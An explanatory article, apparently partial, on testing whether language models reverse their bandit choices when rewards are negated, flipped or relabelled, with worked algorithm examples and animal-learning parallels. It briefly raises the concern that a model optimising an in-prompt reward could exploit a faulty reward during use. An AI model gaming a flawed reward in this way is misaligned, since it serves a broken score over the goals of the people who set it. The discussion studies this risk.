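# Do language models reverse their choices when rewards are reversed? Evidence from bandit and sequential decision experiments

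## What does it mean to reverse the rewards of a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts and produces text. Developers now often run such a model as an agent. The model tries a task, receives a score, and tries again with the earlier attempt and its score included in its prompt (the text it takes as input). Scores often rise over repeated attempts. Many researchers describe this gain in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. That description may be wrong, because a model could improve merely from seeing more attempts at the task, whatever their scores. Reversing the rewards is a way to check, because a model that picks an option for its reward should drop that option when the same outcome counts as a loss.

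The answer matters for how such systems fail. A model that optimises whatever reward appears in its prompt can exploit a faulty reward during use, without further training. A model that copies its past attempts will instead repeat old mistakes. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, warn that storing failures in an agent's memory may lead it to repeat them when its designers hoped it would explore.

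### A bandit with two buttons

The simplest setting for the test is the multi-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses among a few options ("arms") whose average rewards are unknown. For example, the player might choose between two buttons that each give 1 point or nothing. The blue button gives the point with probability 0.7, and the green button with probability 0.3. Over 100 presses, always pressing blue earns 70 points on average, always pressing green earns 30, and tossing a coin for each press earns 50.

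The player does not know these odds and sees only the result of the button just pressed. Early results can mislead. After one press of each button, blue looks better with probability 0.49, green looks better with probability 0.09, and otherwise they tie. So the player has to use some presses to learn which button is better (exploration) before relying on the results (exploitation).

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form of a bandit problem, with K arms and T rounds. Choosing arm a yields a reward of 1 with probability μ_a and 0 otherwise, so μ_a is the arm's mean reward. The goal is to maximise the total reward. In the paper's experiments, the best arm has a mean of 0.5 + Δ/2 and every other arm has a mean of 0.5 − Δ/2, so the gap is Δ. The hard task has five arms and a gap of 0.2, and the easy task has four arms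 and a gap of 0.5. The two-button case has a gap of 0.4.

A language model plays this game entirely through text. A prompt for it could look like this:

```
You have two buttons, blue and green. Each gives rewards at its own
fixed average rate, which you do not know. Your goal is to get the
highest total reward over 100 rounds.
```

Your choices and rewards so far:
blue button, reward 1
green button, reward 0
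blue button, reward 1

Which button do you press next?
```

The model answers with a colour. An ordinary program then draws the reward, adds a line to the record and sends the whole text again. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same throughout. So if the model's choices change between round 4 and round 90, the cause must be the added text, or chance if the model's answers are partly random.

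Real experiments use a similar setup. In *TextBandit*, Lim, Damerla and colleagues (2025) used two slot machines with win rates of 65% and 30%. Each run lasted 25 rounds, with a new prompt every round and a plain record in words ("Slot machine 1 won"). Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied the prompt more systematically, combining five either-or choices into 32 designs. These choices included whether to hint at the need for exploration and whether to let the model reason before answering. Another choice, which matters for reversal, was whether the record listed every round or gave only the number of presses and the average reward for each button. The prompt in *DORA Explorer* (2026) again has five coloured buttons and uses the summarised record.

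A reversal test needs a model that has learned the ordinary task. Lim and colleagues found that one small model, Qwen3-4B, chose the best machine 89.2% of the time, while another, Phi-2, did so 25.4% of the time. Random choice scored 31.8%, so these figures seem to pool games with up to five machines. Phi-2 had acquired no preference for the better machine, so reversing its rewards would show very little.

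### Policies and learning from a prompt

A policy is the rule or probability distribution by which an agent chooses its actions. With two buttons, a model's policy in round t comes down to a single number, the probability that it answers "blue":

p_t = π_θ(blue | q, C_t)

Here θ stands for the weights, q for the instructions and C_t for the record up to that round. Kwon and colleagues use this notation to point out that θ is constant. Only C_t grows, so the policy can change only through the record.

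In a contextual bandit, each round also shows an input, and the best choice depends on it. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) builds contextual bandits from classification tasks. In one task, the model reads a bank customer's query, such as a complaint about a declined transfer, and has to name the customer's intent, which is one of 77 possible labels. The feedback tells the model whether its answer was right, but does not reveal the correct label after a wrong answer.

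In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Usually somebody has supplied correct answers for the examples. In-context reinforcement learning instead uses the model's own past actions and the rewards they received. Monea and colleagues stress that the model therefore has to come up with a good answer itself before the prompt can contain one. The term "reinforcement learning" is a little unfortunate here because it suggests that the rewards cause the change in behaviour, which is disputed.

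### Five ways to reverse a reward

Researchers reverse rewards in several ways that are easy to confuse. The table shows the line of the two-button prompt that each method changes, followed by three control conditions.

| Change | Ordinary line | Line after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward negation | blue button, reward 1 | blue button, reward −1 |
| Feedback relabelling | blue button: correct | blue button: wrong |
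| Recorded-reward flip | blue button, reward 1 | blue button, reward 0 |
| Goal inversion | Your goal is to get the highest total reward | Your goal is to get the lowest total reward |
| Contingency reversal | blue button, reward 1 (typical up to round 50) | blue button, reward 0 (typical from round 51) |
| Control: no reward shown | blue button, reward 1 | blue button |
| Control: random rewards | blue button, reward 1 | blue button, reward 0 or 1 at random |
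| Control: all zeros | blue button, reward 1 | blue button, reward 0 |

Reward negation replaces each reward r with −r and keeps the stated goal as "maximise reward". When rewards are 0 or 1, only the lines that report a reward of 1 change, to −1. The line "green button, reward 0" stays the same, but 0 is now the best possible reward.

A recorded-reward flip keeps the past actions in the prompt but gives the good ones low scores and the bad ones high scores. Kwon and colleagues compute the new score as r_max − r + r_min, the highest possible reward minus the actual one plus the lowest possible one. For rewards of 0 and 1, that is 1 − r. Suppose that after ten rounds, the record shows that blue was pressed seven times for five points and green three times for one point. The average rewards are 0.71 for blue and 0.33 for green. Negation changes them to −0.71 and −0.33, and the flip changes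 them to 0.29 and 0.67. Green comes out ahead by the same margin both times, because the flip is a negation with a constant added. If a model responds to only one of them on the same record, the cause must be how it handles the numbers as text, such as the minus sign.

Holding the past actions fixed ensures that the two prompts differ only in their rewards. If a tester instead negates the rewards from round 1 and lets the model play on, a model that responds to them will press green more often, and the record will fill up with different presses. By round 50 the two prompts will differ in both actions and scores, so the tester can't tell which difference changed the model's choice. Kwon and colleagues therefore ran their experiments both with a growing record and with a fixed one. Their record consists of trajectories, each showing one attempt at a task with the score printed underneath. An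 attempt in their experiments is a complete computer program or a series of moves in a text game, while in the button game it is one press.

Feedback relabelling swaps the words that express the reward. Monea and colleagues turn each reward into a short sentence that either confirms the model's answer and praises it or says the answer is wrong and encourages the model to do better. In their inverted condition, they swap these two kinds of feedback. Such words have much more meaning in ordinary language than a bare 0 or 1, so a model might well respond to swapped words but not to swapped numbers.

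None of these three changes can be detected from the prompt alone. A prompt in which blue keeps earning −1 describes a bad blue button, and only the tester, who knows the original, can tell that the rewards were reversed. Goal inversion leaves the rewards unchanged but tells the model that lower is better, so the model has to apply an unusual instruction to an ordinary-looking record. As a check, a tester can negate the rewards and invert the goal at the same time. Minimizing the total of −r is the same as maximizing the total of r, so the two changes together restore the original task, and a model that works from the rewards should go back to blue.

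Contingency reversal changes which option is more likely to be rewarded partway through, while the meaning of reward stays the same. For example, from round 51, blue gives a reward with probability 0.3 and green with probability 0.7. This is a non-stationary bandit, one whose reward distributions change over time, a type listed by Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*. The tester leaves the old results unchanged and adds new ones below them, so the model has to deal with both in one prompt. The prompts of Krishnamurthy and colleagues and of *DORA Explorer* both state that each button has a "fixed but unknown mean", which becomes false under a contingency reversal. A model that relies on that statement has a good reason to switch late, so a tester who keeps it in the prompt cannot attribute all of the delay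 to a tendency to repeat old choices.

### What the controls are for

Four rows of the table can end in the same line, "blue button, reward 0", so we can learn little from a single line and have to compare whole records.

In the ten-round record above, seven of the ten lines are blue. A model that repeats the most common action will press blue whatever the rewards are. Testers can measure this tendency on its own by removing the rewards. Random rewards keep the reward field but make it uninformative. Kwon and colleagues draw them from the rewards that actually occurred, which keeps the mix of high and low scores realistic. In a short record, random scores can favour one button by luck, so a tester needs many records. All-zero rewards make every past attempt look like a failure. Monea and colleagues also test a milder condition in which they invert only 10% of the rewards.

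We can now distinguish three outcomes. Suppose a model presses blue with probability 0.8 when the record shows the true scores. If the probability stays at 0.8 when the scores are flipped, the model's choice doesn't depend on the reward. If it drops to 0.6, the reward matters, but the choice has not reversed because the model still favours blue. If it drops to 0.2, the choice has reversed. Saying that flipped rewards "reduce" the preference for blue could describe either 0.6 or 0.2, so it leaves unclear whether the choice reversed.

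### The test began with labels

Reversal tests on language models started with the labels in in-context learning rather than with rewards. A typical prompt contains some film reviews, each with the label "positive" or "negative", and then a new review for the model to label. An obvious test is to make the labels on the example reviews wrong.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave language models prompts containing examples, usually 16, and replaced the correct labels with random ones. They tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 datasets. Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average drop of 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. They also tried making every label wrong, which is closer to a reversal. In three of four cases, the examples kept 92% to 100% of their benefit. In the fourth,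 GPT-J on classification tasks, performance dropped by nearly 10 points. Min and colleagues concluded that the examples mostly help by showing which labels exist, what the inputs look like and what format to follow, and that the model takes the link between input and label from its earlier training.

That conclusion was too broad, partly for reasons already visible in the data. Two of the three cases where random labels made almost no difference came from MetaICL, a model specially trained for in-context learning, which Min and colleagues suspected had learned to ignore how inputs and labels were paired. On one financial dataset, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by almost 14 points. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) repeated the random-label experiment with newer models on nine tasks, and examined the probabilities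 the models gave to the right label as well as their answers. When a model given correct labels did better than guessing, random labels almost always made it significantly worse. Kossen and colleagues point out that the 2022 study used only 16 examples, that random labels do more damage as the prompt gets longer, and that only one of the models in that study had more than 20 billion parameters. But when the labels contradicted what a model had picked up in training, its performance levelled off before it had fully adopted the new rule.

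Flipped labels give a model the opposite information, rather than just removing information as random labels do. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested flipped labels on six two-way classification tasks. The researchers put 16 examples per class in the prompt, flipped a growing share of the labels, from none to all, and scored the answers against the true labels. A model's accuracy stays the same if it ignores the flip, drifts to 50% if the flip merely confuses it, and falls below 50% if it follows the flip.

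Size made a large difference. Small models' accuracy hardly changed even when all the labels were wrong. OpenAI's GPT-3 models dropped to about the level of guessing and stayed there. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all of them flipped, so it mostly gave the answers that the examples called for. Google's PaLM models got as low as 31%. Their instruction-tuned versions, which had extra training on tasks phrased as instructions, never fell clearly below guessing. This suggests that training can make a model worse at following a reversal, but Google Research's *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* reports large improvements in following flipped labels after fine-tuning that emphasises the link between inputs and labels.

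These models are old, and the experiments are best taken as history. The result for large models also shouldn't be applied directly to rewards, because a model can pass the flipped-label test by imitation. The examples pair positive reviews with "negative", so a model that continues the pattern writes "negative" under the next positive review. With flipped rewards, imitation gives the wrong answer. The record contains seven presses of blue, most of them now paired with a zero, and a model that continues the pattern presses blue again. To switch to green, it has to treat the number as a measure of how good the press was.

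## What would a reinforcement learner do when the sign changes?

Bandit algorithms treat the number as a measure of how good a press was, so we can compare a language model with them. Their rules are short enough to work through by hand on the blue and green buttons. On some records, even an algorithm that learns from reward presses the same button before and after the sign flips.

### Thompson sampling

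Thompson sampling comes closest to a mirror image. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over each button's chance of winning. In each round it draws one random value from each distribution and presses the button with the higher draw, so it still sometimes tries a button it knows little about. *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011) describes the algorithm for buttons that pay 1 or 0. Each button starts with the distribution Beta(1, 1), which treats all chances between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After S wins and F losses, its distribution is Beta(S + 1, F + 1).

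Suppose blue has won 7 of 10 presses and green 3 of 10. Blue's distribution is then Beta(8, 4), with a mean of 0.67, and green's is Beta(4, 8), with a mean of 0.33. The draw for blue is higher 96% of the time. If we count every win as a loss and every loss as a win, blue has 3 wins and 7 losses, which gives Beta(4, 8), and green gets Beta(8, 4). The two distributions have swapped, so the probability of pressing blue falls from 0.96 to 0.04.

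The two buttons don't have to be pressed equally often. In the ten-round record from earlier, blue earned five points in seven presses and green one point in three. Thompson sampling presses blue with probability 0.85 on that record and 0.15 on the flipped one. These probabilities add up to 1 because the algorithm starts with a uniform distribution over each button's win rate θ. Swapping wins and losses turns θ into 1 − θ, which leaves a uniform distribution unchanged. With a starting distribution that favored high win rates, the two probabilities would no longer add up to exactly 1.

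This swap is a recorded-reward flip. Negation is harder to handle because the algorithm only counts wins and losses and cannot record a reward of −1, so someone has to recode 0 as a win.

### Averages, bonuses and preferences

Epsilon-greedy works with any numbers. It stores an average reward Q(a) and a count N(a) for each arm a. After each press it raises the count by one and updates the average with the new reward r:

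Q(a) ← Q(a) + [r − Q(a)] / N(a)

An ε-greedy learner presses the button with the higher average reward with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks at random. If ε is 0.1, it presses the button with the higher average 95% of the time. If blue averages 0.7 and the other button 0.3, negating the recorded rewards changes the averages to −0.7 and −0.3, and the probability of pressing blue drops from 0.95 to 0.05.

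The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) adds a bonus for buttons it knows little about. In the version given by Lin (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning and Bandits for Speech and Language Processing*, it presses the button with the highest value in round t of

Q(a) + √(2 ln t / N(a))

The bonus depends only on the counts, so it keeps its sign when the rewards change theirs. If each button has had ten presses, both bonuses are 0.78 and UCB switches from blue to green as expected. The ten-round record gives a different result:

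| Record | Blue (7 presses) | Green (3 presses) | UCB presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 + 0.83 = 1.54 | 0.33 + 1.26 = 1.60 | green |
| Flipped | 0.29 + 0.83 = 1.11 | 0.67 + 1.26 = 1.93 | green |

UCB presses green both times, first because green has been tried less and then because it also has the better average. A tester who saw only these two choices would conclude that the algorithm ignores reward. Testers can avoid this mistake by using records with equal counts or by looking at many records instead of one.

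The gradient bandit stores no estimate of what a button pays. It keeps a preference H(a) for each button and turns the preferences into probabilities:

p(blue) = e^H(blue) / (e^H(blue) + e^H(green))

After pressing button A and receiving r, it compares r with a baseline b, usually the average of all rewards so far, and changes both preferences:

H(A) ← H(A) + α (r − b)(1 − p(A))

H(other) ← H(other) − α (r − b) p(other)

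Here α scales the size of the step. Suppose both buttons have probability 0.5, the baseline is 0.5 and α is 0.4. If pressing blue gives a reward of 1, the probability of choosing blue rises to 0.55. With negated rewards, the same press gives −1, the baseline is −0.5, and the probability falls to 0.45. Negating the rewards reverses the direction of every step on a given record, although the steps may differ in size because they also depend on the current probabilities.

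All these algorithms rank the arms by their mean rewards. Adding a constant c to every reward changes each arm's mean from μ to μ + c, so the best arm stays the best. Negating every reward changes each mean to −μ, which reverses the ranking. A flip also reverses the ranking.

With more than two arms, a reversed ranking can be a poor test. In the hard task of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, one arm has an average reward of 0.6 and the other four have 0.4. After the sign flips, the formerly best arm is the worst and the other four tie for best. A player who chooses at random then picks one of the best arms 80% of the time, so a tester should check whether the model chooses the formerly best arm less than 20% of the time.

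### Why gains and losses are not mirror images

A learner that estimates rewards needs a starting value for buttons it has never pressed. Programmers often choose zero, and this affects which buttons the learner presses. For example, a purely greedy learner always presses the button with the higher estimate. If blue always gives a reward of 0.7 and green always gives 0.3, the learner presses one at random first, because both estimates are zero. The reward raises that button's estimate above zero, so the learner never tries the other button, and half the time it stays with green forever.

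Negating the rewards gives blue a reward of −0.7 and green a reward of −0.3. The first press brings a loss, so the untried button, still valued at zero, looks better. The learner presses it, gets a loss there too, and settles on green, which is now the better button. This happens in every run, whereas the same algorithm gets the ordinary task right in only half its runs.

Random payments reduce the contrast but don't remove it. If the buttons pay 1 or nothing at the usual odds, the greedy learner presses at random until one of them pays. It then stays with that button, because an average that includes a 1 can't fall back to 0. The first payment comes from green in 30% of runs. After negation, the learner is certain to try both buttons eventually, but it can still settle on the wrong one. If green's first press gives −1 and blue's first press gives 0, blue's average will always stay above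 −1, so the learner won't return to green.

Lin notes that the first few presses tend to raise the values of tried arms above those of untried arms that start at zero, which discourages exploration. *Successor-Predecessor Intrinsic Exploration* (2023) covers the opposite case, in which agents start at zero and receive an exploration reward that is never positive, so every untried action looks attractive. To check whether this alone explained their agent's performance, the researchers also gave competing agents optimistic starting values. Those agents improved but still explored much less efficiently. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) makes the general point that adding a positive constant to every reward has the same effect as lowering the starting values, which makes a learner conservative.

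The starting value can also separate negation from a flip on one and the same record. Many algorithms replace 1/N(a) in the update with a constant step, such as 0.1, so that recent rewards count for more. The starting value then fades slowly. Suppose that blue has paid 0.7 on each of nine presses and green 0.3 on its only press. The estimates are:

| Record | Blue (9 presses) | Green (1 press) | Higher estimate |
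|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.43 | 0.03 | blue |
| Negated | −0.43 | −0.03 | green |
| Flipped (1 − r) | 0.18 | 0.07 | blue |

The learner reverses under negation but not under the flip, because one press has barely moved its estimate for green from zero. So if a language model responds to only one of these changes, the minus sign could be the reason, but the model may also be assuming that a button it knows little about is worth about zero.

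Gradient methods have a similar asymmetry, which depends on the baseline. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied natural policy gradient, a relative of the gradient bandit that takes larger steps after unlikely actions. One arm always gave a reward of 1 and the other always gave 0. The researchers fixed the baseline at −1, which amounts to adding 1 to every reward, so pressing either arm made the learner more likely to press it again. They call this "committal" behaviour. Out of 100 runs of 200 steps, 5%, 14% or 22% got stuck on the worse arm, depending on the step size. Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this. When the baseline is high compared with the rewards, most presses look like losses and the learner becomes less likely to repeat them, which can slow learning but makes the learner less likely to get stuck. The researchers also prove that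 the ordinary policy gradient does better on this two-armed problem, so getting stuck depends on the algorithm as well as on the sign of the rewards.

A baseline that follows the learner's own average reward removes most of the problem, because it shifts and changes sign with the rewards. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that a baseline equal to the current policy's expected reward can guarantee that natural policy gradient finds the best policy, mainly, it argues, by making updates less committal.

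This matters most when a model plays with reversed rewards from round 1. An agent that explores more under losses than under gains may simply be learning from reward with a starting value near zero. Testers should expect the preferred button to change, but they shouldn't expect the model to learn at the same speed or explore as much in both conditions.

### Tasks with several steps

Pressing a button affects only the reward for that press. In a maze or a text game, an action also changes the situation (the "state") in which the learner makes its next choice. The learner tries to maximise the total reward over a whole attempt, or episode. If every reward changes sign, every policy's total does too, so the best policy for −r is the worst policy for r.

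*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports an accident at OpenAI in which a bug reversed the sign of the reward while researchers were training a language model's weights. Reversing the reward alone would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty that keeps the model close to natural language, so the model learned to write fluent text of the kind people rated worst. Human raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and soon the model wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. Because the model learned through changes to its weights, the accident doesn't show how a model responds to rewards in its prompt.

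The worst policy does not have to take the opposite action from the best policy in every state, as a corridor of five cells shows. The agent starts in cell 1 and can move left or right. Moving left in cell 1 leaves it where it is. Reaching cell 5 gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode, and other moves give no reward. The tester stops any attempt after 20 moves.

An agent that makes a fixed choice in each of the first four cells has 16 possible policies. Only one, "always right", gets from cell 1 to the goal. If the reward at the goal is −1 instead, that policy becomes the worst and the other 15 tie for best with a total of zero. Those 15 include "always left" and also walking to cell 4 and then pacing between cells 3 and 4. A tester who expects the agent to go left would wrongly count the pacing as a failure to reverse.

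Taking the opposite action can even be a mistake. For example, an agent might start in cell 3, with a new exit worth +2 in cell 1 and the existing exit worth +1 in cell 5. If later rewards count only slightly less than immediate ones, the best policy is to go left from every cell. After the rewards are negated, the opposite policy of going right from every cell takes the agent to cell 5, where it now receives −1. The best policy for the negated rewards is to stay between the exits and lose nothing.

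With a reward of −0.1 added for every move in the original corridor, going straight to the goal in four moves earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Negating the rewards gives the agent 0.1 for every move and −1 for reaching the goal. The direct route then earns −0.6, while pacing for all 20 moves without reaching the goal earns 2.0, so the agent should avoid the goal.

In the corridor, flipping the rewards no longer has the same effect as negating them. A flip replaces each reward r with c − r, where c is the sum of the highest and lowest rewards. Over an episode of T moves, the new total is cT minus the old total. If all episodes have the same length, as in a bandit game of 100 rounds, cT is the same for every policy and does not affect which one is best. If the agent can end an episode early, a positive c favors longer episodes. The table gives the totals for the corridor with a step cost, then with a bonus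 of 0.1 per move instead.

| Rewards | Straight to the goal (4 moves) | Pacing (20 moves) |
|---|---|---|
| Step cost 0.1, goal +1 | 0.6 | −2.0 |
| The same, negated | −0.6 | 2.0 |
| The same, flipped (0.8 − r) | 2.6 | 18.0 |
| Step bonus 0.1, goal +1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| The same, negated | −1.4 | −2.0 |
| The same, flipped (1.2 − r) | 3.4 | 22.0 |

With a step cost, the agent should avoid the goal under both negation and the flip. With a step bonus, it should hurry to the goal under negation to limit its losses, but never reach it under the flip.

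This problem has caused trouble in ordinary machine learning. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) examines programs that learn to imitate an expert and reward themselves for moves that look expert-like. One common formula for this reward is never negative, so a longer path can earn more. In the paper's three-state example, the expert goes straight to the goal and collects about 0.77, while a path that doubles back once before finishing collects about 1.06. A formula that gives only negative rewards makes programs end the episode early, so it can look successful in tasks where speed is the aim, even if the program has learned nothing from the expert.

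*DERAIL* (2020) turned the example into two diagnostic tasks with the same layout. Every reward is +1 in one and −1 in the other, so the best policy changes from staying to leaving. *Reward Centering* (2024) makes the same point about constants. Subtracting one from every reward is harmless in a task that never ends, but in the paper's episodic example it makes every reward zero, so all policies become equally good.

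Kwon and colleagues avoid the difficulty by flipping one score for each complete attempt. The constant is then added only once per attempt, however long the attempt was, so the ranking of past attempts reverses exactly.

### What rival explanations predict

A language model might choose blue without learning from reward. The table compares four simple agents given the same two-button record, in which most presses were blue and blue earned more.

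- A reward learner treats the score in the record as its reward and tries to increase it. Like a bandit algorithm, it has no access to the written goal.
- A copier repeats the action that appears most often in the record.
- An agent that follows prior knowledge gives the answer it would have given without the record.
- An instruction reader reads the stated goal, works out the average score of each button, and picks the one that fits the goal.

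| Change | Reward learner | Copier | Prior knowledge | Instruction reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward negation | green | blue | no change | green |
| Feedback relabelling | green | blue | no change | green |
| Recorded-reward flip | green | blue | no change | green |
| Goal inversion | blue | blue | no change | green |
| Negation and goal inversion together | green | blue | no change | blue |
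| Contingency reversal | green, after a delay | blue | no change | green, after a delay |
| No reward shown | no preference | blue | no change | no preference |
| Random rewards | no consistent preference | blue | no change | no consistent preference |
| All zeros | no preference, or green | blue | no change | no preference, or green |

Negation, relabelling and flips tell apart agents that use the reward from agents that don't, but they can't tell the reward learner from the instruction reader. Only the two rows with goal inversion can, because in those rows the instruction changes what a high number means.

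The copier and the agent with prior knowledge both fail to reverse, for different reasons. Prior knowledge gives a model little basis for choosing between coloured buttons, apart from perhaps a habit of naming the button listed first, which a tester can detect by changing the order. It gives a much stronger basis in the banking task of Monea and colleagues, where a model that recognises a complaint about a declined transfer may keep giving the sensible label whatever the feedback. To tell such a model apart from a copier, a tester needs a record in which the most frequent answer is not the sensible one.

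In the all-zero row, algorithms that explore tend to press green. After seven failures on blue and three on green, Thompson sampling presses green with probability 0.67. The copier presses blue, so this control helps distinguish copying from exploration.

Even a good learner can take a long time to switch after the rewards are reversed. Suppose an epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 has pressed blue 45 times and green 5 times by round 50, with average rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, and the odds are then swapped. If the results follow the new odds exactly, green's average takes about 69 more rounds to overtake blue's, so the learner wouldn't switch before the end of a 100-round game. With a constant step size of 0.1, which gives old results less weight, the change takes about 22 rounds. Slow switching is therefore weak evidence against learning from reward, since the expected delay depends on how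 the learner weighs old results.

Real models may also mix strategies. A model that uses Thompson sampling in 30% of rounds and otherwise copies a random line of the ten-round record would press blue with probability 0.75 on the original record and 0.54 on the flipped one. Reward affects this model's choices, but flipping it doesn't reverse the preference for blue. Two ordinary strategies can therefore produce an intermediate result without a special, weaker kind of learning.

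### The pigeons that pecked away their food

Animal psychologists faced the same problem of interpretation in the 1960s, as Lewon and Domjan (2026) describe in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*. Brown and Jenkins found that pigeons start pecking at a lit key if grain regularly follows the light, even though the pecks do nothing to produce the grain. Of 70 birds, 68 pecked within 160 trials. The grain may have accidentally rewarded the pecks, or the birds may have pecked because the light predicted food, regardless of whether pecking had any effect.

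An omission schedule can separate these explanations, because the action cancels a reward that would otherwise arrive. Sheffield had already tried it on dogs, one of which kept salivating for 800 trials even though salivating prevented the food from arriving. In 1969, Williams and Williams applied the schedule to pecking. A key lit up for six seconds and grain followed, unless the bird pecked the key. An animal guided only by the consequences of pecking should stop. All ten birds that began on this schedule learned to peck anyway, and nine kept pecking. Other birds, which had first earned grain by pecking, slowed only slightly after the switch and kept pecking for more than 1,000 trials.

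A later experiment, *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, showed that consequences did affect the pigeons' pecking, although the earlier result alone makes them look like copiers. Pecking a red key cancelled the grain, while pecking a white key had no effect, and the researchers matched how often grain arrived on the two kinds of trial. All eight birds pecked the white key substantially more. When the researchers swapped the colours, the pecking shifted too, but the birds never completely stopped pecking the key that cancelled the grain.

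*Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* (Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi, 2014) describes another of the 1969 experiments, in which Williams and Williams lit a harmless key next to the harmful one. The birds moved their pecks to the harmless key, and when the two keys swapped roles without warning, the birds soon switched too. So pigeons that couldn't stop pecking could still reverse a choice between two keys. A language model might likewise reverse its choice in a two-button test but fail at a task where it has to withhold a favourite response.

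The well-known original finding is also in some doubt, because pigeons largely stopped pecking when Sanabria and colleagues later ran a similar procedure. Lesaint and colleagues reproduce both results with a computer model that adds together two learning systems. One plans ahead and learns that pecking loses the grain. The other attaches value to whatever predicts food, including the key. Simulated birds keep pecking when the second system has a large weight and stop when its weight is small. The researchers set the weights by hand to match the data, and the two experiments also differed in procedure, so the model is only a possible explanation for the different results.

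### Is the instruction reader a genuine reinforcement learner?

The instruction reader reverses its choices whenever it should. Whether this counts as reinforcement learning depends on the definition. Some people would hesitate to call it that, since the agent might only be doing arithmetic on a list of numbers.

On a behavioural definition, an agent learns from reward if, across different buttons and ranges of scores, it becomes more likely to take actions with higher scores in its record and less likely to take actions with lower scores. The instruction reader meets this definition as long as it is instructed to maximise the reward. A spreadsheet that averages the rewards for each button and selects the highest average would meet it too, but such a spreadsheet is already a greedy bandit algorithm. The update rule for epsilon-greedy gives the same average as adding up the rewards at the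 end and dividing by their number. If two agents rely on this average, no test of their choices can show which one updated it round by round.

A mechanistic definition concerns what happens inside the agent. A strict version requires the agent to store a value for each option and update it using a prediction error, the difference r − Q(a) between the reward received and the reward expected. Choices alone can't show that an agent does this, so researchers have to look for these quantities inside the language model. The strict version also excludes much of what the field calls reinforcement learning. In the pigeon model, for example, only the system that attaches value to the key uses prediction errors. The planning system uses a learned model of what each action leads to, yet Lesaint and colleagues describe both as reinforcement learning systems.

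The behavioural definition seems better for deciding whether a model reverses its choices, because the question is about choices. It also covers much of the practical concern about faulty rewards, since an agent can exploit a faulty reward by doing arithmetic as well as by learning from prediction errors.

The mechanism matters when somebody wants to change the agent's behaviour. If a new sentence in the prompt asks for the lowest total, an agent that follows instructions will abandon the high-scoring button, while one that learns only from reward will keep pressing it until the scores change.

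## In a plain bandit, do models change arms when gains become losses?

No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. A direct test would negate the rewards in a bandit that a language model plays well and check whether the model picks a different arm. This would be inexpensive to run. Kwon and colleagues flipped the scores on a model's past attempts at longer tasks, but did not flip the rewards in a bandit.

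The closest evidence comes from bandit studies with other aims. Two of them used machines whose payoffs are exact negatives of each other, but neither reports whether models changed arms when gains became losses.

### Losses in the theory, rewards in the prompt

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral and Llama 3 70B on decisions framed as keeping losses low, with losses ranging from 0 to 10. Most games had 25 rounds and two actions. In each round, the model stated a probability for each action and then saw the results of both, including the one it had not taken.

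The researchers measured performance by regret:

regret = player's total loss − total loss of the best single action in hindsight

For example, if a player lost 90 points but would have lost 75 by always choosing blue and 125 by always choosing green, the regret is 90 − 75 = 15 points. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its regret per round shrinks toward zero.

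GPT-4 met this standard in most tests, whether the losses were random or followed a trend. It sometimes had lower regret than two standard algorithms for such games, while the weaker models did worse. In games of 500 rounds, GPT-4o received running totals instead of the full record. With uniformly random losses, its regret grew roughly as t^0.85, compared with t^0.6 for one of the algorithms. Doubling the number of rounds therefore multiplied the model's regret by about 1.8 and the algorithm's by about 1.5.

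The models failed in a game designed to penalise their choices. The game gave a loss of 10 to whichever action GPT-4 had just favoured and 0 to the other, and the researchers could not rule out that regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. A learner that always picks the action with the lowest total loss so far would also fail, because its choices are predictable, so the failure is poor evidence that the model ignored its losses.

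The paper's theory is about losses, but its printed prompts contain a "reward vector" and an instruction to maximise total expected reward. In the printed explanations, the models also treat high numbers as good. This doesn't affect regret, which stays the same if every loss ℓ becomes a reward of 10 − ℓ, but it matters a great deal for testing reversal, because the models apparently never had to treat a high number as bad.

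Even if the prompts had shown losses and asked the model to minimise them, success would have demonstrated only that a model can follow that instruction from round 1, because it would have had no earlier preference to abandon. In the two-button game, this would negate the rewards and reverse the goal at the same time, so blue would still be the right answer.

The results are evidence against simple copying. The record listed the outcomes of both actions in every round and seems to have left out the model's own choices, since one model remarked that its previous policy was missing. With no most common action to copy, GPT-4 must have used the outcomes. But in a reversed bandit, the outcomes favour one button while the most common action in the record is pressing the other, and these games don't show which of the two a model would follow.

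### Filling in the missing losses

Park and colleagues also ran some true bandit games, but before the model saw the record, they filled in a number for the action it had not taken. If the model had given action a the probability π(a), and the program then drew that action, they reported its loss as

ℓ(a) / π(a)

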